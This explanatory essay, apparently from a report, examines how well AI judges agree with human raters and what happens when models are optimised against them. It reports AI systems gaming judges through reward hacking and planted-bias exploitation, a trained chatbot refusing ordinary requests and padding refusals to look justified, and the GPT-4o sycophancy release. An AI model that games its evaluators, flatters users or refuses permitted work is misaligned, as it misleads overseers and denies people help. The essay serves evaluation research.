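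## Where do judges and people diverge on new kinds of cases?

Developers can test for a known bias because they know which cases would reveal it. It is harder to plan for a new kind of case, one unlike those in the validation set, and average agreement gives little warning of it. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations concern a drug approved last month. A judge agrees with people on 40% of these conversations and on 90% of the rest, so its overall agreement is

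$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.89$$

The new cases lower the average by one point. In a validation set of 100 conversations, sampling error alone is about three points.

The validation set may also contain none of the new cases. If they make up a share s of all cases, a random sample of n items misses them with probability

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-s)^n$$

A sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of missing a kind of case that makes up 1% of the total. The developer would need about 300 items for a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and about 1,000 on average to find ten. If the judge matched people on four of those ten, its true agreement on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

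A larger sample doesn't help with a kind of case that didn't exist when the developer drew the sample. If the drug conversations later grow to 20% of the total, the judge's overall agreement falls to 80%, although the judge hasn't changed.

The same problem appears in real validation results. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write about 34 identity groups, including religions, races and disabilities. GPT-5-mini labelled each text as hate, not hate or not applicable (which covered refusals). The researchers also labelled 100 texts from each model, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 87.6% of the 900 texts. Agreement was only 64% on texts by OPT, an older Meta model, mostly because GPT-5-mini labelled harmless texts as hate. Agreement was 100% on texts by GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two recent OpenAI models.

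Those perfect scores don't show that the judge can recognise hate, because the two models refused about 83% of the prompts and wrote nothing hateful. Adding more of their texts to the validation set would raise the average without improving the judge.

### New tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models on 20 datasets that people had already labelled, usually giving the models the same instructions as the people. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for judging which answers followed an instruction, 0.01 for medical safety, and −0.24 for DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. Its average kappa across all the datasets with categorical labels was 0.28.

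A negative kappa means the judge agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Models often refused to label sensitive items or gave an explanation instead, and the researchers filled these gaps with random labels. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, so they could explain the result on medical safety but not the kappa of −0.24. People also agreed weakly on DICES-990, where a single rater's kappa with the group's combined label was 0.27.

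Human disagreement doesn't explain all the low scores. On one set of dialogues, a single rater had a kappa of 0.58 with the combined label, and GPT-4o had 0.05. On a recipe-rating task, GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with the combined human score than a single rater's did, at 0.78 against 0.65.

Agreement can also fall within a single task when the cases become trickier. The instruction-following benchmark LLMBar has a second part with answers designed to mislead judges. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on the ordinary part to 0.58 on the misleading one, and that of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, fell from 0.72 to 0.20. A developer who had tested only the ordinary cases would have thought the two judges fairly similar.

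Agreement can also fall on newer material. On English-to-German translations, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.63 for a set from 2020 and 0.22 for one from 2023. The sets may differ in more than their date, and if the newer translations were better, the judge would have had smaller differences to detect. Still, the 2020 result would have poorly predicted the judge's performance on the 2023 set.

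All the models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which developers usually want a judge to rate. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples did not reliably help. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels for each task before using it.

These judges date from 2024, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. On DICES-350, a similar set of safety ratings, GPT-4o had a kappa of −0.22 with crowd workers in 2024. Two years later, a few judges passed *AltRA-Test* on that dataset, though a pass means less when human raters agree so weakly with each other. But every judge failed on loneliness, so performance still depends heavily on the task.

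### Changing familiar cases on purpose

Developers can test a judge on new kinds of cases before they arrive. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that rewrites answers whose correct label is known. Some rewrites break the rubric and should change the verdict. Others only paraphrase the answer, alter its length or add blank lines, and should not change the verdict.

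None of the four judges tested with the tool was reliable across all four benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, changes to spacing and indentation caused more errors than paraphrasing did. Some of the other failures were minor. For example, when the judges scored school essays from 1 to 6, a score one point off counted as a miss, but GPT-4o's scores were only 0.23 points from the target on average.

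One benchmark consisted of transcripts of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. The researchers edited 16 transcripts to violate the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of them, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14. When transcripts were edited to comply with the rubric, Gemini correctly judged 12 of 16 compliant, and the other three models each got 15 right. Gemini therefore seemed too strict and Claude too lenient.

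With 16 transcripts, a difference of three could easily be luck. The other benchmarks had only ten items per test. A person also had to correct 14 of the 16 violations, because the model that edited the transcripts had its own safety restrictions. Tests like these can suggest where a judge needs a larger check, but they are too small to rank judges.

### Cases that need an expert

Whether a judge agrees with people can depend on which people the developer asks. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the same pairs of answers in their own fields, and ordinary people recruited online then did so too. The table shows how often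 the raters agreed overall, where guessing would give 50%.

| Raters compared | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and ordinary people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and ordinary people | 76% | 76% |

A developer who validated GPT-4 against ordinary people would have reported 80% agreement and might have stopped collecting human labels. Both groups judged the same prompts and answers, so the lower agreement with experts came from what the experts knew or valued. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned ordinary people's preferences because developers collect most training feedback from them. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model they tested on datasets with graded scores correlated more strongly with non-experts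 than with experts.

The experts' explanations describe some of the problems that GPT-4 often overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told a user what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to an answer about the ketogenic diet because explaining the diet's dangers mattered far more for someone with diabetes.

The experts and GPT-4 also used different standards of clarity, which is a formalisation gap. The experts wanted a short explanation that a patient could follow, whereas GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert lowered its agreement with psychologists on clarity from 70% to 40%.

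The study is too small for precise comparisons. All the GPT-4 figures in the table are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with each of the 25 prompts counting once. If so, the gain from the expert instruction comes from a single prompt in each field. The clarity figures probably rest on about ten verdicts. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between experts and ordinary people, but their analysis seems to treat many ratings of the same 25 prompts as independent evidence.

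Later judges have agreed more closely with experts. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored clinical summaries with a rubric already validated for human use. Its intraclass correlation with human evaluators was 0.818, and the median difference between their scores was zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes agreement with experts across the field as moderate to strong, but calls for careful validation before clinical use.

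These results don't retest GPT-4's weakness in judging advice. A judge can check a summary against the patient's record, but judging dietary advice requires knowing what a good dietitian would have added. OpenAI's grader for *GDPval* came closer to the agreement between experts than GPT-4 did in the two health fields, but the tasks and scoring differ too much to attribute the smaller gap to better judges.

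### Place, language and identity

General medical training may not supply local knowledge. In a 2026 study from Rwanda in *npj Digital Medicine*, researchers compared AI judges with local clinicians on 524 responses and 11 criteria. The best judge matched the clinicians on four criteria, but no judge matched them on demographic bias. A developer who checked only those four criteria would have thought the best judge was ready for use.

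Agreement can also vary with the people whom a text describes. GPT-5-mini labelled the original HateBench texts as well, and Becker and colleagues compared its labels with the existing human ones using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The F1 score combines the share of the judge's "hate" labels that people agree with and the share of hateful texts that the judge catches. It was 0.865 overall, 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.955 for texts about Mormons, but only 0.754 for texts about Asian people and 0.761 for texts about Black people. F1 tends to be higher when more of the texts are hateful, so part of the difference may come from how many of the texts about each group were hateful. The rest would mean that the judge is less reliable about some of the groups that hate-speech rules are meant to protect.

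Much of the evidence about judges comes from English. Norman and colleagues used only English data, as did Bavaresco and colleagues, apart from translations. Mukherjee and colleagues found that in Indian languages, judges agreed with each other about linguistic acceptability much more than they agreed with people, which suggests that English results may not carry over to other languages.

### Problems that are hard to solve

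Judges have improved greatly on questions with a correct answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collected difficult questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. Since one model wrote both answers, the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models.

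The judge saw each of the 350 pairs of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as an error. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. That is about twice the 25% expected from a judge that guessed afresh each time, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing. A more careful prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 56.6%. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, later reached 80.9%.

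Norman and colleagues reported scores of up to 96.4% in 2026, but they counted one judgment per pair, which is easier. GPT-4o scored 66.7% by their method, ten points above its earlier score, so 66.7% is the fairer starting point for measuring progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released less than two years after GPT-4o, had an error rate of 3.6%, down from GPT-4o's 33.3%.

This progress may not extend to answers from today's strongest models. Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, even though it was the weaker judge on the original set. Each set contains questions that the model behind the answers answered inconsistently, so it is especially hard for that model. The 2026 judges were tested on questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently in 2024, and they might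 do much worse on pairs that include their own mistakes.

Tan and colleagues also compared how often each model solved the problems with how often it picked the right answer as a judge (see table).

| Model | All: solves | All: judges correctly | Coding: solves | Coding: judges correctly | Maths: solves | Maths: judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
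| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 37.5% | 64.3% |

Overall, the models were about as good at judging solutions as at producing them. This is a reason for caution when a judge rates a model stronger than itself, because the stronger model will solve problems the judge can't. But every model was better at judging maths than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it.

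Special training may let a weak model judge a stronger one. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while the ordinary version scored 40.9% as a judge. Some of that gain comes from the scoring method. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict, and guessing would score 50%.

Order effects can also be a sign that cases have become too hard. In Norman and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini but fell by about two-fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can monitor this rate without human labels, although it won't reveal mistakes that a judge makes in both orders.

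### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

Sometimes the new case is a behaviour that nobody has set out to measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update three days later (FXStreet, 2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

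OpenAI said in May that its offline evaluations, which test a model before release, had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

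Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The case is strong in hindsight, but testers' impressions are hard to act on. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. To decide how much weight to give these impressions, OpenAI would also need to know how often testers felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine.

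The episode is only indirect evidence about AI judges, because some offline evaluations, such as the multiple-choice test GPQA, don't need a judge, and the users who liked the update were people. Quick human ratings also missed the problem. The testers had an advantage because they could report something that no rubric covered. A judge that only scores listed criteria can't do that, however well it agrees with people on those criteria.

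OpenAI promised broader evaluations and more user testing before release. A new test for sycophancy would help, but an AI judge might not apply it the way people would. Sycophancy is no longer a new problem, yet in 2026 the leading judges in *EUDAIMONIA*'s second check still disagreed with people about flattery.

### Would human raters do better?

An AI judge's failure on a new kind of case is a reason to keep human raters only if the humans would do better, and often they wouldn't. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers can't reliably check difficult proofs or code in the time they have. In the test with errors planted in medical papers, even the weakest model caught more errors than the human reviewers did.

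A second RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), recommends using AI judges to replace or assist non-expert graders in large evaluations. The judges' average errors were considerable, ranging from 9 to 25 percentage points, but the best judge did as well as a group of non-experts, and sometimes better, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The human comparison was a small pilot, so it is weaker evidence for replacing non-experts than the recommendation suggests, and it provides no support for replacing experts.

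Progress is clearest on problems with a correct answer that a stronger model can work out for itself. Judges also seem to agree well with clinicians on summaries when they have a detailed rubric and the source record. Progress is much less clear when the standard depends on what a particular group of people knows or values, as with flattery, loneliness or demographic bias in Rwanda. Whether more capable judges could close those gaps is a separate question. Human raters wouldn't necessarily close them either, because a rater from another country could miss the same things as the judge, so a developer who wants to apply Rwandan clinicians' standard would need to recruit them as raters.

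## What happens when systems are optimised against the judge?

Developers measure a judge's agreement with people on outputs that nobody has optimised to score well with the judge. When they then train a chatbot on the judge's scores, or use the scores to choose among its answers, they select for outputs that the judge rates highly. Some of these are good, and others are overrated. The longer the optimisation continues, the more overrated outputs it finds, and the less the outputs being judged resemble those on which agreement was measured.

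Suppose 5 in every 1,000 of a chatbot's answers are bad but get a higher score than any good answer. A validation set of 100 answers has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If a developer generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad answer is

$$1 - 0.995^n$$

If the judge overrates a kind of answer that makes up 1 in 200 of a system's outputs, the chance of generating at least one such answer is 5% for 10 answers, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000, even though the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers stays the same. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by making the overrated kind of answer more common.

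### The 2022 measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality with human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As the proxy's score climbed, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

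To express how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the optimised model produces answer y, and π_init(y) is the probability that the original model does. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score:

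$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The left-hand curve is for generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, and the right-hand curve is for reinforcement learning. R is the gain in gold score over the original model. α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

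For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 answers it is 5.91, so d is 2.43. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (values chosen only for illustration), the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or 0.95. Other values of n give:

| Answers per question | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, a developer gets the best result by stopping at about 147 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then gave good predictions for up to 60,000.

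One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado, and scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole. It scored 0.55 with the gold model, slightly more than the sponge, so the gold model was flawed too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

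Random errors alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus unrelated, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy's. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, it would rise half as much as the proxy's. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but beyond some length they stop improving while the proxy's score keeps rising.

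Larger proxies and more labels reduced over-optimisation. A larger language model didn't over-optimise sooner, though the researchers compared only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, and correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

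### Do stronger judges remove the effect?

Recent experiments with AI judges show that a stronger judge is harder to exploit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics. The reward depended on whether an AI judge, which didn't see the correct answer, accepted the solution. The table compares the start of training with step 150 on 200 problems held back from training.

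| Judge | Model in training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Training with the strongest of these judges made the models neither better nor worse, but the judge still accepted more of their answers, including one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five points, so it could have improved more than it did with the judge. The smaller model made no clear gain even then, so the judge may not explain its lack of improvement. These models are very small by current standards. The experiment also showed no initial rise in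 accuracy like the one seen in 2022, and the judge's existing mistakes just became more common.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that apply rubrics. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what it stands for. The Scale AI team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used to train with rubrics a year earlier, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria for medical questions, and the strong judge on 92%.

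Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge. The judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

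Training against the weak judge still improved the model. Its score on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics rose until step 200, then fell, losing a quarter of the gain by step 450. The model trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end. A developer watching only the weak judge's score would have had no reason to stop at step 200, because that score kept rising.

The strong judge couldn't correct for flaws in the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it compared medical answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. More accurate marking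 against the rubric would not close this formalisation gap.

The panel consists of AI judges, so people might have compared the answers differently. But such judges usually favour longer answers, which would have helped the trained model. The untrained model won anyway, which makes the reversal more convincing.

### Biases that training finds late

Developers can't rule out over-optimisation by checking a model early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge so that they could see when training began to exploit them. The reward was the ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself:

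$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. They tried four biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the biased score kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two runs it never began, though longer training might have changed that.

The model exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature already appeared often in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because training reinforces the feature along with the good qualities that accompany it. A check at step 100 would have missed several of the biases. By the end, training with the bias towards self-praise had lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted bias had raised it to 47.4.

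### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale repeated the 2022 design with current kinds of judge. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores, and then trained chatbots against the Qwen3 judges. Among judges that scored without reasoning, larger ones delayed over-optimisation and led to a higher peak in the gold judge's scores, but every chatbot trained against them still ended up over-optimised.

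Some judges reasoned before giving a score. Agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was a poor guide to what would happen in training:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell late in training |
| The same, with rubrics for each prompt | 0.897 | Fell late in training |
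| 8 billion, reasons in its own way | 0.860 | Stayed low |
| 4 billion, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |

The two reasoning judges had almost the same alpha but opposite results. An agreement figure averages over ordinary answers, but training depends on how the judge scores unusual ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect rewards, describes a similar mismatch. A checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, but training against it led to better chatbots.

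The high scores in the last row were misleading. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from one chatbot, based on Llama 3.1 8B. Throughout these answers, it refused ordinary requests and added text that made the refusals look justified to a judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this pattern didn't solve the problem.

The same answers also scored well with a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the chatbot scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Chatbots built on two other models didn't do as well there, and the strongest judges of 2026 might detect the trick. But the result shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit weaknesses that several judges share. Training with the stronger judge had not removed the problem, and the gold judge failed to detect it.

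### Over-optimisation without training a chatbot

A developer can also over-optimise by rewriting a system's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that did this to raise a judge's score. The program added standard wording that the judge favoured but that contributed nothing to the answers.

The judge's 80% agreement with human labels also came partly from fitting it to its validation set. Its developers had adjusted its instructions until it reached that figure on 15 software projects, but on the full set of 54 it matched the labels only 51.9% of the time. If each project counts once and the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched the labels on 12 of those 15 and on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

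### The dispute over search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about a related problem that arises even when nobody trains a system against the judge. They need relevance judgments, which are ratings of how well a passage answers a query. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, teams submit ranked lists of passages. Trained assessors rate the passages, and their ratings determine how well each system did.

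*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that using language models to judge relevance could be circular, since the judge might resemble the systems it evaluates. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source judge based on a method from Microsoft's Bing search engine. It suggested that language models might outperform assessors who don't fully understand what a searcher wants.

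Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested the AI judge UMBRELA on 77 submissions from 19 teams to TREC 2024. UMBRELA rated passages for all 301 queries, and NIST's assessors rated passages for 27 of them without its help. The rankings of submissions based on the two sets of ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. The match didn't improve when assessors corrected UMBRELA's ratings or rated only the passages it had not rejected. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments for measuring how well whole systems perform.

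This was a fairly strong test. The queries were new, so the language model couldn't have memorised ratings for them, and NIST's assessors were more reliable than casual online workers. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, but leniency doesn't necessarily change a ranking.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected that the high correlation came partly from submissions that were easy to tell apart. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51. One submission, which Clarke's team had built to exploit automatic evaluation, ranked fifth when UMBRELA judged it and 28th when the human assessors did.

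Clarke and Dietz's deeper objection builds on an argument by Ian Soboroff of NIST, who wrote *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) and co-authored the study they criticise. They quote him as saying that "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A judge that rates passages for relevance can also rank them, so a developer can build the judge into a search engine. If the same judge then evaluates the engine, the engine's ranking will match the judge's exactly, and no other system can score higher. A system that ranks passages better than the judge does will lose points wherever the two rankings differ.

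Clarke and Dietz simulated this by having UMBRELA reorder the results of every submission. They measured quality with NDCG, which reaches 1 when the most relevant passages come first. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's ratings, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the assessors' ratings. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five. Five systems form ten pairs, so −0.40 means that UMBRELA put seven pairs in the wrong order. Ten pairs are too few to prove much, especially with 27 queries, but the inflated scores are stronger evidence.

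Reordering results with UMBRELA also improved the search engines, generally raising the assessors' scores. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) repeated the simulation and concluded that such judges are valid for evaluating systems that don't use them. Circularity therefore makes a judge's ratings unsuitable for comparing systems that contain that judge, or one much like it, but the ratings still have value for evaluating other systems.

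One practical reply to the circularity argument, already considered in the 2023 paper, is that a judge can still recognise improvements if it is too expensive to run inside a search engine or has information the engine lacks. But the paper also noted that an engine can use an expensive judge to reorder just the top few results. A system may also gain an advantage without access to the exact judge. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found that judges built from ranking models rated their own model highest and models of the same family next.

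Clarke and Dietz hold that only people can set the standard, because search engines exist to serve people. This explains why it is a problem for an engine to contain the judge that scores it. An engine that could ask human assessors before showing its results would also get a perfect score, but it would have given them what they wanted, whereas a perfect score from UMBRELA only shows that the engine matches UMBRELA.

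### Remedies during training

The commonest remedy limits how far training may move the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual objective, which subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and a larger τ keeps the new model closer to it. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, although they warned that other training settings might change this. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation either. A developer also has to know where to stop, and can't tell that from the training judge's score.

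Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, because people rate the new kinds of answer that training has produced and developers then update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, with new labels before each:

$$\text{gain in gold score} = \beta\, d \ln k$$

If α is 1, β is 0.5 and the total distance is 4, one round gives a gold score of 1.23 and two rounds give 2.61. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to the total. The researchers didn't test it and expected it to fail for very short rounds. It also doesn't cover answers that mislead both people and the judge.

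Developers who can't afford new labels can make the reward harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including combining reward models, randomly leaving out some rubric criteria at each step, and repairing faulty rubrics before training. Repairing the rubric could help with the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues found, if somebody notices them. Combining judges doesn't help with weaknesses they share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a judge doubted a certain kind of correct answer, the model being trained learned to refuse such questions even if it had the knowledge to answer them. A jury of judges with the same doubt had the same effect.

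Developers can use a separate judge, held back for evaluation, to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel for this, but it needed three leading models at every check. They also tried a signal that needs only the probabilities of the model in training. It measures how closely the model's behaviour without the rubric resembles its behaviour with the rubric in the prompt. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. However, it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

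A judge held back from training can also share the training judge's weaknesses. GPT-4.1 did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers found the problem by reading the answers.

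## Does agreement on past cases show that the intended meaning has been captured?

Training a model against an AI judge can produce answers that the judge accepts but people would reject, even if the judge and people agreed on nearly every answer before. The judge may have learned people's standard but misapplied it to unusual answers, or it may always have applied a different standard that happened to give the same labels on ordinary answers. The agreement figure from before training would be the same in both cases, so it is unclear whether any such figure can show that a judge has captured what people mean.

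### The case for yes

If people and an AI judge have applied the label "harmful" in the same way to several thousand varied answers, including threats, medical advice, jokes and chemistry homework, it is hard to say what else the judge would need to know what people mean by the word. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that for most purposes the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Parents conclude that a child understands "dog" when the child uses it for many kinds of dog and not for cats, and they don't look for anything beyond that usage. On this view, understanding a word consists mostly of agreeing with others about how it applies across a wide range of cases.

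Developers already accept agreement on past cases as evidence that a human rater understands the intended concept. A new rater reads the rubric, labels some practice items and starts work if the labels match those of experienced raters. When an AI judge has passed the same test on thousands of items, the evidence that it has captured the concept seems at least as strong. A developer who trusts the new rater but not the judge should be able to name a relevant difference between them.

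Statistical learning theory adds a guarantee. If a developer tests one judge on n cases drawn at random, then with probability of at least 1 − δ,

$$D \le \hat{D} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

D̂ is the share of test cases on which the judge and people disagree, and D is that share over all cases from the same source. With 1,000 cases and δ at 0.05, the last term is 3.9 percentage points, so a judge that disagrees with people on 5% of the test would disagree on at most 8.9% of all such cases. If the developer picked the best of 20 prompts on the same test, 1/δ becomes 20/δ and the limit rises to 10.5%. The bound holds regardless of how the judge produces its labels.

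A test of agreement on past cases supports conclusions only about cases from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a contract about a model's average performance on future data of the kind it was tested on. Nobody seriously disputes that contract. The objections concern cases outside it, and whether a judge that fulfils it has learned what people mean.

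### Many rules fit the same labels

If a validation set is missing ten kinds of case, and each kind could be labelled harmful or harmless, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label them, all consistent with the set. A judge could have learned any of these and would get the same agreement figure.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. In one experiment they trained 100 language models to score how similar two sentences are. The models differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each model's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.87 and 0.90, so by the usual test the models were nearly interchangeable.

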